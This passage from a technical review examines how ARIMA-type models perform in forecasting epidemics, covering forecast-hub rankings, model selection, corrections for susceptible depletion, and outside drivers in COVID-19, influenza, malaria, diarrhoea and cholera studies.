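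Forecasts of deaths had the same bias. In four waves that Cramer and colleagues examined closely, the models' forecasts were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. The ensemble's 95% prediction intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes in some states, such as Florida and North Dakota. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. *Ex-Post Evaluation of COVID-19 Mortality Forecast Models* (Duerst and Bohk-Ewald, 2022) tested four widely used models of deaths across many countries and also found turning points especially hard to forecast.

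Models that represented transmission also had these failures, and some performed poorly on average. In the comparison by Cramer and colleagues, two such models, UMass-MechBayes and UCLA-SuEIR, had relative scores of 0.63 and 1.37, which were among the best and worst, respectively, of all 28 models.

In influenza evaluations, errors were largest at the peak rather than during the rise. Delphi found that errors in 2024–25 were about twice as large around the peak as before or after it. However, Delphi defined the peak as the period when admissions were at least half of their maximum, and measured errors in number of admissions, so the same percentage error would be larger in those weeks because there were more patients. Lopez and colleagues adjusted for this and defined peaks more narrowly, as times when cases were barely changing and a flat forecast would be nearly right.

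Some of the difficulty at influenza peaks is real, though. The share of outcomes inside the forecast ranges doesn't depend on the size of the counts in the same way, and in 2023–24 it was lowest for 30 December, when admissions peaked. The ensemble's 50% range also missed the rise in November and the decline in January.

Cramer and colleagues advise against judging models only by how well they forecast turning points, because this rewards a model that constantly predicts sudden changes. For example, a model that predicts a peak every week of a ten-week rise will be right once and wrong nine times, but it will get a perfect score if it is tested only at the peak.

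### How autoregressive entries have ranked since 2020

Hub rankings include several entries that are autoregressions or close relatives of them:

| Target and period | Entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US influenza-like illness, 2010–2017 | SARIMA with seasonal differencing | 6th of 22 |
| US influenza-like illness, 2010–2017 | SARIMA without seasonal differencing | 10th of 22 |
| US COVID-19 cases, 2020–2022 | MUNI-ARIMA | 16th of 51 |
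| US COVID-19 deaths, 2020–2021 | CMU-TimeSeries | 11th of 28 |
| US COVID-19 deaths, 2020–2021 | CEID-Walk, a random walk | Level with the flat baseline |
| US COVID-19 admissions, 2024–25 | UMass-ar6_pooled | 2nd, behind the ensemble |

CMU-TimeSeries, Delphi's entry, had a relative score of 0.78 for deaths, but it used case counts as well as past deaths. The random walk scored 1.00 because its central forecast is essentially the same as the baseline's.

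The best recent result belongs to a pooled autoregression, a model that uses the same weights for every place. In its simplest form, with six past values, it reads

$$y_{i,t} = c + \sum_{k=1}^{6} \phi_k\, y_{i,t-k} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

where $i$ is the state. The constant $c$ and the weights $\phi_k$ have no subscript for the state, so the data from all states go into estimating seven numbers. In practice, forecasters first put the states on a common scale. Pooling helps when records are short. Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, point out that the hospital admissions series begins in 2020 and that its first two seasons were abnormal, which left only about two usable seasons. A yearly SARIMA model for one state would have almost nothing to learn from. Fifty states provide much more data, although less than fifty times as much, because they share the same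 winters.

Delphi's review gives UMass-ar6_pooled an average score of 37.8 for COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25, compared with 35.2 for the ensemble and 44.8 for CMU-TimeSeries. This is a strong result for a linear rule, but the season was an easy test because few models took part and many states had only a weak winter wave of COVID-19 or none.

Influenza rose and fell much more sharply that winter, and autoregressions did less well. In a sample of forecasts, Delphi found that its models had predicted the downturn far too early and that its pure autoregressions made this error most severely. Delphi had fitted one of these autoregressions to the same eight weeks of the year in earlier seasons. Influenza reached higher levels and lasted longer in 2024–25 than in those seasons, so the model's weights probably reflected declines that had come sooner and from lower levels. This is a seasonal form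 of the return to past averages that critics complain about. Well-performing models from other teams also predicted the downturn too early, so the error was not limited to autoregressions.

This error is the opposite of the one in the COVID-19 case forecasts, which often predicted further increases at the peak. Delphi also tried extrapolating a straight line from the last four weeks, a method that never predicts a downturn while the trend is rising. Its forecasts at and after the peak were usually close, but occasionally they were off by an enormous amount. The model Delphi submitted, CMU-TimeSeries, combined autoregressions with straight lines and averages of past seasons. Its average influenza score was 139.7, slightly better than the ensemble's 140.8, while the best model, PSI-PROF, scored 128.6.

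A pooled autoregression was also one of three parts of Flusion, the winning influenza model in 2023–24. But Ray, Wang and Wolfinger (2024), in *Flusion*, attribute its success mainly to another part, gradient boosting, a machine-learning method trained on several surveillance series and many places at once. Of the 28 models in the CDC's evaluation, only Flusion beat the ensemble, and nine failed to beat the flat baseline. A smaller share of models had beaten the baseline in 2021–22, when only 6 of 23 did, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*.

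A model's rank in one season is a poor guide to its rank in the next. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes InfluPaint, which adapts a technique for generating images. InfluPaint ranked 24th of 27 models on the weighted interval score in 2023–24 and 1st of 36 in 2024–25, after its developers had improved it. On the relative score, which gives less weight to the largest states, it ranked 11th in the second season. PSI-PROF ranked first in Delphi's review of that season, presumably because the review covered a different set of forecasts. Small differences in rank are therefore weak evidence of whether ARIMA is a good method.

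ARIMA models are still used. A CDC chart of more than 30 influenza forecasts from February 2026 includes one called NIH-Flu_ARIMA, but it doesn't give accuracy scores (CDC, 2026).

Evidence from Europe is more limited. For Italy's Influcast hub, *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) compares a baseline with a neural network constrained by transmission equations. The network's average error was 15% lower than the baseline's in 2023–24 and 22% lower in 2024–25, although its forecast ranges contained fewer of the outcomes in the first season. The comparison doesn't include an ARIMA model, so it's unclear whether a simpler model would have improved on the baseline as much.

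### Malaria alerts in Madagascar

In Madagascar, clinics in a surveillance network report malaria cases daily by text message, and a website analyses the counts automatically. *Analysing trends and forecasting malaria epidemics in Madagascar* (Girond, Randrianasolo and colleagues, 2017) describes how a SARIMA model was added to this system to warn of outbreaks.

Girond and colleagues tested the model on two sites on the southeastern coast, whose data they merged into one series. The model included rainfall and the dates of bed-net distribution campaigns. They held back the last 52 weeks of data, then moved through them a week at a time, refitting the model and forecasting again. They counted a week as an outbreak if cases exceeded a threshold based on the 90th percentile of the site's record.

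Up to four weeks ahead, the model predicted 83% of outbreak weeks (its sensitivity) and correctly gave no alarm in 78% of other weeks (its specificity). The test year had 16 outbreak weeks and 36 others, so the model would have given about 13 correct alarms and 8 false ones. With about three in five alarms correct, the model may be accurate enough to prompt a check of drug stocks, but not to justify an expensive emergency campaign. Beyond five weeks, sensitivity and specificity both fell below 75%.

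The test imitated live use but was retrospective. The system detected a real outbreak in October 2014, but it used the percentile threshold on cases already reported, not the SARIMA forecast. Girond and colleagues acknowledge that the model could predict that cases would cross the threshold but not how high they would go.

The study also has no naive baseline, which could have done well because outbreak weeks tend to come in runs. If all 16 had come in a single run, forecasting that each week would have the same status as the week four weeks earlier would have caught 12 of them and given 4 false alarms, for a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 89%. With two separate runs of eight weeks, this rule would have caught only 8 and given 8 false alarms. Whether the SARIMA model added much therefore depends on how the outbreak weeks were spread over the year. The simple rule can never predict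 an outbreak before it starts, so the most useful figure would be how often the SARIMA model did.

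## How the models are specified and tuned in practice

Analysts originally chose p, d and q by studying charts, which took training. Software now chooses them in seconds, so the complaint about manual tuning is largely out of date for these three numbers. However, analysts still make several other decisions, some of which affect an epidemic forecast more than p and q do.

### The Box–Jenkins routine

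In the first two of the routine's five steps, the analyst transforms the data, usually by taking logs, and then differences the series until it looks stationary. A test such as the Dickey–Fuller test helps the analyst judge whether more differencing is needed.

In the third step, the analyst uses two charts to find candidate values for p and q. The first shows the autocorrelations, the correlations between the series and its own values one or more periods earlier. The second shows the partial autocorrelations, the correlations that remain after allowing for the values in between. An AR(1) with a weight of 0.8 has autocorrelations of 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 at the first three lags, but its partial autocorrelations are 0.8 at the first lag and zero after that. In general, the partial autocorrelations are zero after lag p if the model has only past values, and the ordinary ones are zero after lag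 q if it has only past errors. If the model has both, neither chart has a clear cutoff, and the analyst has to try different combinations of p and q.

Autocorrelations estimated from real data are almost never exactly zero, even when the true values are, so analysts usually ignore any estimate within $1.96/\sqrt{n}$ of zero, where $n$ is the number of observations. That threshold is 0.17 for 132 observations and 0.42 for 22. A moving-average model with one past error, weighted 0.5, has an autocorrelation of 0.4 at the first lag, which an analyst with 22 daily counts could easily dismiss as noise.

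The fourth step is to estimate the weights, usually by finding the values that make the observed data most probable. Finally, the analyst checks the residuals, the model's one-step errors on the data used to fit it. If they are still correlated with one another, the model has missed a pattern. The Ljung–Box test combines their first $m$ autocorrelations $r_k$ into one number:

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

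A large $Q$ sends the analyst back to the third step.

*Early Warning and Prediction of Scarlet Fever in China* followed this routine with monthly cases from January 2011 to August 2022. The partial autocorrelations cut off after four months and the autocorrelations had a twelve-month pattern, which suggested four past values and one seasonal difference. The automatic selection software chose the same terms and added one seasonal error term. With an index of internet searches as an extra input, however, the software chose one past value, two past errors and no seasonal difference. The orders therefore depend on what else is in the model and are not a fixed property of the disease.

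### How the automatic search works

Rob Hyndman and Yeasmin Khandakar published the most widely used search in 2008, as part of a free package for the statistical language R. As Kandula and Shaman and Chowell and colleagues describe it, the search has four steps:

1. Apply the KPSS test. If it rejects stationarity, difference the series and test again, up to two differences. This sets d.
2. Fit four starting models, with (p,q) equal to (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (2,2), and keep the one with the lowest AIC.
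3. Raise or lower p, q or both by one, and move to the variant with the lowest AIC.
4. Stop when no variant improves the AIC or the search reaches its limits on p and q.

The AIC of a model with $k$ estimated parameters is

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

where $L$ is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the model makes the observed data. An extra weight is worth including only if it raises $\ln L$ by more than 1.

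Ospina, Gondim and colleagues (2023), in *An Overview of Forecast Analysis with ARIMA Models during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, give enough figures for a reader to follow a model search by hand. They fitted nine models to 60 days of COVID-19 data from Recife, Brazil, differencing the data twice in each. The table shows six of these models with their root mean squared error (RMSE), which penalizes large misses heavily, and their mean absolute percentage error (MAPE).

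| Model | AIC | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(0,2,0) | 800.4 | 232.1 | 9.13% |
| ARIMA(1,2,0) | 793.9 | 215.3 | 7.88% |
| ARIMA(0,2,1) | 770.8 | 174.8 | 7.42% |
| ARIMA(2,2,2) | 766.8 | 159.5 | 7.56% |
| ARIMA(2,2,1) | 765.6 | 160.7 | 7.67% |
| ARIMA(3,2,0) | 772.3 | 171.3 | 7.31% |

The search starts with the first four models, of which ARIMA(2,2,2) has the lowest AIC. Dropping one past-error term lowers the AIC by 1.1, and none of the other published models does better, so the search would end at ARIMA(2,2,1). A full search would also try a few orders that the study doesn't list. ARIMA(2,2,2) has the lowest RMSE, and ARIMA(3,2,0) has the lowest MAPE.

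The choice among these three probably matters little, because with two differences and no constant, all of them forecast a straight line in the long run. That follows from the earlier decision to difference twice, which was made without using the AIC.

The automated search chooses d using the KPSS test, whereas analysts who choose it manually often use the Dickey–Fuller test. Because the two tests start from opposite assumptions, an analyst and the software could choose different values of d for the same few weeks of an outbreak.

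Searching for the orders automatically mainly helps when there are many places to forecast. *Evaluating data-driven methods for short-term forecasts of cumulative SARS-CoV2 cases* covered 187 countries, too many for anyone to sensibly read a pair of charts for each one every day. Kandula and Shaman reran the search every week for eleven places because different phases of an influenza season may need different orders. *Forecasting COVID-19 confirmed cases, deaths and recoveries* used the search because the orders were "somewhat difficult to choose".

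### What the analyst still has to decide

An automatic search starts only after someone has prepared the data and set its limits. Those decisions include:

- **The transformation.** Kandula and Shaman took logs because one of their three methods required it, and then did the same for the other two for consistency.
- **The length of the season.** A year has 52 or 53 reporting weeks, so Kandula and Shaman set the season to 52.18 weeks when they removed the seasonal pattern. A 52-week season would slip by a full week in under six years.
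- **Known calendar effects.** They also supplied week numbers as an extra input so that the models could allow for unusual figures around Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year.
- **Limits on the search.** In Ziyang County, Xu and colleagues allowed up to five ordinary and two seasonal terms of each kind, which makes 324 combinations for any given differencing. They capped the search at 100 fits.
- **The training history.** The most recent data alone gave the best results in the Ontario COVID-19 study, but a model with yearly terms needs several years.
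- **How often to refit.** A model refitted every week can recover from a change that a model fitted once will keep missing.
- **Outliers and reporting changes.** Software treats a jump in the counts as real unless the analyst removes it or adds a variable for it.

### Why a low AIC does not protect against change

The AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data from the process that produced the old data. In the earlier example of a town and a city with identical case counts, any given ARIMA model has the same AIC for both, even though only the town's epidemic is about to peak.

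Old data can also delay the switch to a better model after a change. Suppose two models have the same number of parameters, and the first has a log-likelihood 0.1 higher than the second in each of 104 ordinary weeks. After a new variant arrives, the second model's log-likelihood is higher by 1 each week. If the fitted weights change little, the software will keep choosing the first model for ten weeks and switch in the eleventh. With only 26 weeks of earlier data, it would switch in the third.

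Modellers can instead choose the orders by forecast error. Lei (2025), in *A comprehensive statistical analysis of COVID-19 trends*, tried this on cumulative US cases after the automatic search produced a poor forecast for 27 September to 27 December 2020, when cases surged. Lei tested different values of p and q with a rolling window, fitting each model to a fixed-length stretch of data, forecasting the next observation, and moving the window forward. The best model in this test, ARIMA(2,2,2), had an RMSE of 22,949 cases, compared with 27,648 for the automatic choice, ARIMA(1,2,0).

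That is 17% lower, but the rolling-window choice could not have had a higher error than the automatic choice, because Lei picked the model with the lowest error from a grid that included the automatic choice. The errors were also for one step ahead, whereas the forecast extended three months.

Both models still missed the surge, and their differencing largely explains why. Two differences of cumulative cases are the same as one difference of new cases. Without a constant, which the R software leaves out when d is 2, the forecast of new cases levels off near its recent value. The United States added about a million cases in the week to 15 November alone. Changing p and q could not make such a model forecast a sustained rise, and Lei had left d as the automatic search set it. (The study's methods section says that d was 1, which would have pulled forecasts of new cases down even further.)

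This forecast was the worst of the four that Lei made for the United States, but its model passed the residual check. The Ljung–Box test gave a p-value of 0.37, so it found no significant pattern left in the residuals. The forecast for April to June 2021 was much more accurate, but its p-value of 0.07 was closer to failing. The model for Europe also passed the test but missed a surge in late 2020.

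Lei attributes the misses mainly to new variants, but also mentions policy, behaviour and testing. For Europe, Lei points to Alpha, first detected in the United Kingdom in September 2020. The explanation is less convincing for the United States, where the unusual dates were 8 November, 15 November and 13 December. Lei acknowledges that the method did not detect Alpha or Gamma there, possibly because they emerged only near the end of the year. Something else probably started the American surge, and the study has no data to separate the possible causes.

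### A forecast from 22 days of data

One of the first ARIMA forecasts of COVID-19 used just 22 days of data, from 20 January to 10 February 2020. *Application of the ARIMA model on the COVID-2019 epidemic dataset* (Benvenuto, Giovanetti and colleagues, 2020) fitted one model to cumulative confirmed cases and another to daily new cases. It forecast the next two days and described the epidemic as "reaching the epidemic plateau".

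It is unclear which models the paper used. The text gives ARIMA(1,0,4) for cumulative cases and ARIMA(1,0,3) for new cases, but a table lists ARIMA(1,2,0) and ARIMA(1,0,4). If the text is right, the cumulative-case model had about seven parameters, including a constant and the error variance, with roughly three observations for each. It was also undifferenced, so if it was stationary, it would eventually forecast a falling total, even though a cumulative count cannot fall.

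The forecasts are not quite consistent either. The forecast total rises by 1,552 between 11 and 12 February, but the second model forecasts 2,418 new cases for 12 February. That figure is up from 2,071 the day before, although the paper describes incidence as slightly decreasing.

Then the definition of a case changed. Hubei, the province at the centre of the outbreak, reported 14,840 new cases for 12 February, according to Xinhua's *China's Hubei reports jump in new cases of COVID-19* (2020). These included 13,332 people whom doctors had diagnosed without a positive laboratory test, a group Hubei had not previously counted. WHO (2020) continued to count only laboratory-confirmed cases for consistency, and SciTechDaily reprinted WHO's totals. The table compares the forecasts for 12 February with the case counts under both definitions. The last column adds the 13,332 clinical diagnoses to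 WHO's figures.

| | Forecast | 95% range | Laboratory-confirmed | With clinical diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cases | 45,151 | 42,085–48,218 | 46,997 | About 60,300 |
| New cases | 2,418 | 1,534–3,303 | 1,826 | About 15,200 |

Under the old case definition, both outcomes fell inside the forecast ranges, and the forecast total was only 4% too low. Under the new definition, the total was about 12,000 above the top of its range, and new cases were more than four times their upper limit. Benvenuto and colleagues had warned that their forecasts depended on the case definition staying the same.

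The jump also hid the trend. WITF's *A change in how one Chinese province reports coronavirus* (2020) noted that new cases would have declined again under the old method. A forecaster who fed the new total into an ARIMA(0,2,0) would have forecast about 15,200 more cases for the following day. To avoid that, the forecaster had to know why the number had jumped and either use WHO's series or adjust for the change.

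Predicting a plateau was a much larger error than any in the two-day forecasts. Benvenuto and colleagues expected cases to level off unless the virus mutated, but their series consisted almost entirely of Chinese cases and held no information about how the virus would spread elsewhere. By July, more than 10 million people had caught it, according to *Forecasting the Spreading of COVID-19 across Nine Countries*.

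### How other COVID-19 studies chose their models

Several early studies selected their ARIMA orders by an error measure and got very different models. The nine-country study chose the model with the lowest MAPE for each country, using data up to 10 July 2020. Its models used no differencing for Bulgaria, one difference for Ukraine, Serbia and the United States, and two for Romania, Moldova, Hungary, Brazil and India. These choices lead to different long-run forecasts, ranging from a return to the mean to a straight line that continues indefinitely. For India, the study chose ARIMA(0,2,0), while *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) had chosen ARIMA(2,2,2) from data up to 13 April.

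The Indian study in April compared models by three error measures and then forecast the 20 days immediately after its data ended, so it had no later data for testing its choice of model. Error measured on the fitted data tends to favor larger models, because an extra parameter rarely worsens the fit. The AIC counters this tendency by adding a penalty for each parameter.

The choice of ARIMA order sometimes makes almost no difference to the forecast. In *Forecasting COVID-19 Confirmed Cases Using Empirical Data Analysis in Korea*, ARIMA(3,2,5) had the lowest RMSE and ARIMA(1,2,5) had the lowest MAPE. The researchers used both to forecast cumulative cases for the two weeks after 27 December 2020. The highest forecasts were 70,389 and 69,877, less than 1% apart. Both models differenced the data twice, so their agreement is weak evidence that either was right.

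These examples can't show how common weak testing is. The best available count comes from research on diarrhoea. *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease* (Qi, Nobel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies that forecast the disease in whole populations with many kinds of model. Only three tested their forecasts rigorously on later data. The share may differ for ARIMA studies of COVID-19, but the review suggests that weak testing is not limited to ARIMA.

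### Eleven years of diarrhoea counts in Rwanda

Rwanda's health ministry has the kind of data for which a small SARIMA model makes sense. *Time-Series Analysis and Age-Stratified Forecasting of Diarrheal Disease in Rwanda* (Benimana, Habimana and colleagues, 2026) uses 132 monthly counts for each of two age groups, from January 2015 to December 2025. No weather, environmental or economic data were consistently available at the same national, monthly level, and the researchers considered the record too short for deep learning. Cases peaked between August and November every year, so even a forecast based only on the calendar could help clinics order oral rehydration salts in time.

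One study ran a grid search over up to 128 models per age group and kept the one with the lowest RMSE in rolling tests. Each test covered 21 months and used only earlier data for fitting. The alternatives were a seasonal naive forecast (which repeats the same month of the previous year), automatic exponential smoothing, and a method that removes the seasonal pattern and extends the trend in a straight line.

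| Method | RMSE, under five | MAPE, under five | RMSE, five and over | MAPE, five and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 7,042 | 21.1% | 3,865 | 13.8% |
| Exponential smoothing | 5,259 | 15.7% | 4,331 | 16.1% |
| Seasonal pattern plus trend | 4,616 | 15.7% | 2,320 | 7.6% |
| SARIMA | 1,868 | 6.7% | 2,187 | 9.1% |

SARIMA was much more accurate for young children. For everyone else, it had a slightly lower RMSE than the trend method but a higher MAPE. Benimana and colleagues prefer RMSE because large misses matter most when planning for a surge. That is reasonable, but a 6% advantage in RMSE is small. Selection may also explain part of it, since they chose the SARIMA orders for their low error in the rolling tests and then reported the errors from those same tests. They reserved the last 27 months for a separate test, but the published comparison doesn't include those results.

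The 6.7% error for young children is surprisingly low. Their annual cases more than doubled in 2018 and fell by 19% in 2020, and a model that uses only past counts should have forecast neither change well up to 21 months ahead. Benimana and colleagues skipped test periods with too little earlier data, which may have removed part of the 2018 surge from the test.

Even this careful procedure left room for judgment. For people aged five and over, the Dickey–Fuller test gave a p-value of 0.083, so Benimana and colleagues, using the usual 5% threshold, treated the series as non-stationary and differenced it. They would have treated it as stationary around a trend if they had used a 10% threshold.

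They also had to interpret the record, because the software can't separate changes in clinic attendance or reporting from changes in disease. They attribute the drop in 2020 to fewer people visiting clinics, and they cannot rule out that better reporting contributed to the 2018 surge and the rise after 2021. They recommend updating the forecasts as new counts arrive and treating the 2027 forecasts as rough guidance.

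### The work that other models require

Neural networks usually need more tuning than ARIMA. Kandula and Shaman's network was very small, with a single layer of nodes between its inputs and its forecast. They used the AIC to choose the number of recent values, set the number of nodes with a simple formula, and fixed a penalty on large weights. With six recent values and one from the previous year, such a network has 37 weights to estimate, whereas an autoregression with six past values has six coefficients and a constant. Larger networks also require choosing the number of layers and how long to train, and a short epidemic record leaves little data for testing those choices.

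To build a mechanistic model, the modeller has to decide which groups of people to represent, how long an infection takes to pass from one person to the next, how many people are susceptible at the start and how transmission will change. Studies of patients and their contacts can supply some of these values, which helps when the case series is only a few weeks long. But the forecast can be extremely sensitive to the remaining values, as it was in the model of confinement in Spain.

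Renewal models also share ARIMA's problem of how much history to use, because someone has to choose the window for estimating the reproduction number.

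## Experiments that add to the model or replace it

If ARIMA forecasts go wrong because the model lacks some feature, adding that feature and changing nothing else should reduce the error. Researchers have tried this with the depletion of susceptible people and with outside drivers such as policy and weather. Others have replaced ARIMA, but their results are harder to interpret because the replacement usually differs from ARIMA in several ways.

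### A correction for susceptible depletion

The cleanest test is in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*. Graham Gibson, Spencer Fox and colleagues took ordinary ARIMA forecasts and multiplied them by a factor that shrinks as the predicted cases add up, a method they call epimodulation. If $\hat y_{T+i}$ is the original forecast for $i$ weeks after the origin $T$, the corrected forecast for week $h$ is

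$$\tilde y_{T+h} = \hat y_{T+h}\,\exp\left(-\theta \sum_{i=1}^{h} \hat y_{T+i}\right)$$

The factor lies between 0 and 1 and has the same form as the susceptible share in an SIR model. When $\theta$ is zero, the forecast is unchanged.

In the earlier example of the town, carrying the growth factor forward gave 6,500, 8,450, 10,985 and 14,281 cases. There were 60,000 susceptible people, so a reasonable value for $\theta$ is 1/60,000, which lowers the forecasts to about 5,830, 6,590, 7,130 and 7,310. The true figures were 6,000, 6,480, 6,159 and 5,095. The correction removes about three quarters of the error in week four, but the forecast peaks that week, two weeks after the epidemic does. The peak is late because the correction only scales down a finished ARIMA forecast, which still grows by 30% a week. In the epidemic, fewer cases this week also mean fewer people to infect others next week.

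Forecasters rarely know how many people are susceptible, so Gibson and colleagues estimate $\theta$ from past forecast errors. For each past date, they compute what the ARIMA model would have forecast from the data up to then. They choose the single value of $\theta$ that would have given those forecasts the smallest total squared error. While growth is speeding up, ARIMA forecasts tend to be too low and shrinking them makes them worse, so the best value is zero. A positive value helps only once growth slows and the forecasts become too high.

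In a simulated epidemic with two waves, the corrected and uncorrected forecasts were identical at first. The estimate of $\theta$ rose during the first wave, and the correction helped most just before the second peak. For the first wave of a new disease, then, the correction starts working only after the slowdown has begun. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on data from previous waves.

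The correction also can't distinguish the town from the city that had the same five case counts but where growth had slowed because people reduced their contacts. Its sum starts at the forecast date, so it leaves out past infections, and $\theta$ comes from the case series alone. In practice, $\theta$ reflects how far ARIMA has overshot in the past. Gibson and colleagues describe the method as a constrained bias correction and note that overshooting has several possible causes. An improved forecast would show that the original was too high, but not that the epidemic was running out of people to infect.

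### How much the correction gained

Gibson and colleagues tested the method on hospital admissions in the US states and three territories. They forecast COVID-19 admissions up to 28 days ahead from October 2020 to September 2023, and influenza admissions up to four weeks ahead from January 2022 to May 2023. They used software to choose the ARIMA orders. The table shows how much the correction reduced ARIMA's mean absolute error.

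| Forecasts | COVID-19 | Influenza |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.0% | 17.6% |
| Largest wave | 19.0% | 23.9% |
| One week ahead | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Four weeks ahead | 12.3% | 20.9% |

The gain is larger at four weeks because predicted cases and the uncorrected forecast's error have had longer to build up. ARIMA improved in every state and territory, so the average gain doesn't depend on a few places.

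Even so, most of the error remained. In the Omicron wave, the correction lowered the average error by 28.9 admissions a day per state, or 19.0%, which implies a fall from about 152 to 123.

The paper's "peak" periods, which cover the largest waves, are long. The influenza period lasts four months, and the Omicron period runs from 1 January to 1 March 2022. Omicron admissions peaked in mid-January, so most of that period covers the decline, when a method that can only lower forecasts can improve them more easily than in the weeks before a peak.

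Gibson and colleagues also corrected two other statistical models and found similar gains, except that a spline model (which fits a smooth curve through the data) became 2% less accurate at forecasting one week ahead. They did not score the corrected ARIMA forecasts against a naive baseline, so it's unclear whether those forecasts were better than repeating the latest count.

The results were weaker in real time. In the first half of 2022, the team submitted its uncorrected spline model to FluSight, where it had a weighted interval score of 30.0, worse than the naive baseline's 22.3. The following season, the team submitted an early version of the corrected model, which scored 117.4, better than the baseline's 123.1 but worse than the hub ensemble's 90.2. For COVID-19, the corrected model scored 19.6 over two years, again better than the baseline (24.8) but worse than the ensemble (14.6).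 Because the two influenza seasons differed, the improvement relative to the baseline only suggests that the correction helped.

Gibson and colleagues also applied the correction to past forecasts from the COVID-19 hub's ensemble, covering June 2021 to May 2023. It made them 5.2% more accurate overall and 10.0% more accurate before and during peaks. The ensemble already included many models of transmission, but lowering its forecasts near the peak still helped, so those models had not removed the tendency to overshoot.

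### When an outside driver helps

An ARIMA model can also take outside drivers as extra inputs, and forecasters then call it ARIMAX. With one driver, it reads

$$y_t = \beta x_{t-\ell} + \eta_t$$

where $x$ is the driver, $\ell$ is the number of weeks by which it runs ahead of cases, and $\eta_t$ is the remainder, which follows an ordinary ARIMA model. To forecast $h$ weeks ahead, the forecaster needs the driver's value for week $T+h-\ell$. If the driver leads by at least $h$ weeks, that value is already known. If it doesn't, the forecaster has to forecast the driver too, and $\beta$ times any error in that forecast ends up in the case forecast.

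Suppose each degree of cooling raises cases by 5% in the same week. A weather forecast gives a usable temperature for next week, but four weeks ahead the best guess is close to the seasonal normal, whose effect a seasonal ARIMA model already includes. Temperature therefore adds almost nothing to a four-week forecast, however strongly it affects transmission. More useful drivers are case counts, when forecasting deaths, and school terms, whose dates the authorities publish in advance.

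Komodromos, Malialis and Kolios (2025), in *Investigating Forecasting Models for Pandemic Infections Using Heterogeneous Data Sources*, tested several drivers for forecasting daily COVID-19 cases in Cyprus from October 2020 to December 2022. They compared ARIMAX with XGBoost, one of the tree-based methods in the Ontario study. They split the data into training and test periods in three ways and, for two of the splits, reported separate results for waves and the periods between them. The table shows percentage errors in forecasts of total cases over the next one, two and three weeks.

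| Split | Days ahead | Waves, XGBoost | Waves, ARIMAX | Between waves, XGBoost | Between waves, ARIMAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| First | 14 | 22.3 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 20.7 |
| First | 21 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 42.5 | 25.3 |
| Third | 7 | 12.5 | 12.9 | 16.6 | 13.1 |
| Third | 14 | 11.7 | 24.9 | 23.9 | 17.0 |
| Third | 21 | 13.8 | 32.7 | 31.9 | 19.2 |

In two- and three-week forecasts, XGBoost did better than ARIMAX during waves but worse between them. Komodromos and colleagues attribute this to ARIMAX's assumption of stationarity, which roughly holds in quiet periods but not during waves.

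That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks in the table. The test period in the third split contains only part of one wave. In the first split, the result for waves depends on the error measure. ARIMAX has the lower error in waves at all three horizons (33.7% against 39.8% over 21 days) if the daily percentage errors are averaged, instead of using the error in the total.

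The two models also had different inputs, so the comparison mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the inputs. XGBoost used hospital data, the weather, and an index of how strict government measures were. ARIMAX used only the day of the week and figures derived from the case counts, such as cases by age group and the ratio of this week's cases to last week's.

A separate test of ARIMAX with and without the outside drivers is more informative. In the first split, the inputs derived from case counts cut its average error over seven days from 30.4% to 18.9%, and the outside drivers cut it further to 17.7%. In the other two splits, the outside drivers raised the error slightly, from 22.7% to 23.3% and from 19.6% to 21.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better use of the case counts. Komodromos and colleagues don't explain which values of these inputs ARIMAX used for the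 days it was forecasting. If it used the actual values, all its reported errors are too low.

XGBoost gained more from some drivers, but unevenly. Without the policy index, XGBoost's error in the seven-day total rose from 20.7% to 27.2% in the first split, but only from 14.5% to 15.9% in the second. In the third split, the index never changed during the test period, so it could not help. Leaving out vaccinations made XGBoost more accurate in the first and third splits. Vaccines take weeks to work, and their effect on infections was weaker than on severe illness, so last week's doses are of little use for predicting next week's cases.

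A second measure of the same epidemic can also serve as an input. In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) added influenza hospital admissions to the inputs of a neural network forecasting influenza-like illness from only three years of data. In a test covering only six months, the network's mean squared error fell by 22% for forecasts four weeks ahead but rose by 10% for forecasts one week ahead. The admissions were laboratory-confirmed, so they may have helped the network distinguish influenza from other illnesses with the same symptoms.

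### A cholera model as an input

Forecasters can get a driver with known future values by computing it. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Developing cholera outbreak forecasting through qualitative dynamics*, built a transmission model of cholera in Malawi that tracked people and the bacteria in their environment. They fitted it to 60 weeks of data ending in April 2023 and ran it for another 12 weeks. They then used its predicted infections, delayed by one week, as an input to an ARIMA model and a neural autoregression.

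| Model | Error without the cholera model | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| Neural autoregression | 1.1% | 0.4% |

The input reduced the error of both models by more than half. However, even with no knowledge of cholera built in, the neural autoregression was much more accurate than the ARIMA hybrid. A threshold autoregression (1.9%), which switches between sets of weights, was also much more accurate than the hybrid.

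The published figures suggest that the improvement had little to do with transmission. Ghosh and colleagues describe the data as weekly cases averaging 44,425. Over 60 weeks that would be 2.7 million cases, or about one in eight people in Malawi, so the figures are almost certainly running totals. They rise from 2,007 to 65,833, or by about 1,082 a week on average.

The ARIMA model had the same errors as a random walk with drift, which assumes that the total number of cases will keep rising at its past average rate. If the total had stopped rising, such a forecast would have been too high by 1,082 cases in the first week and about 13,000 in the twelfth, or about 7,030 on average. The published average error is 6,912, so the total averaged only about 120 cases above its last value in the training data. The outbreak was therefore practically over when the test began.

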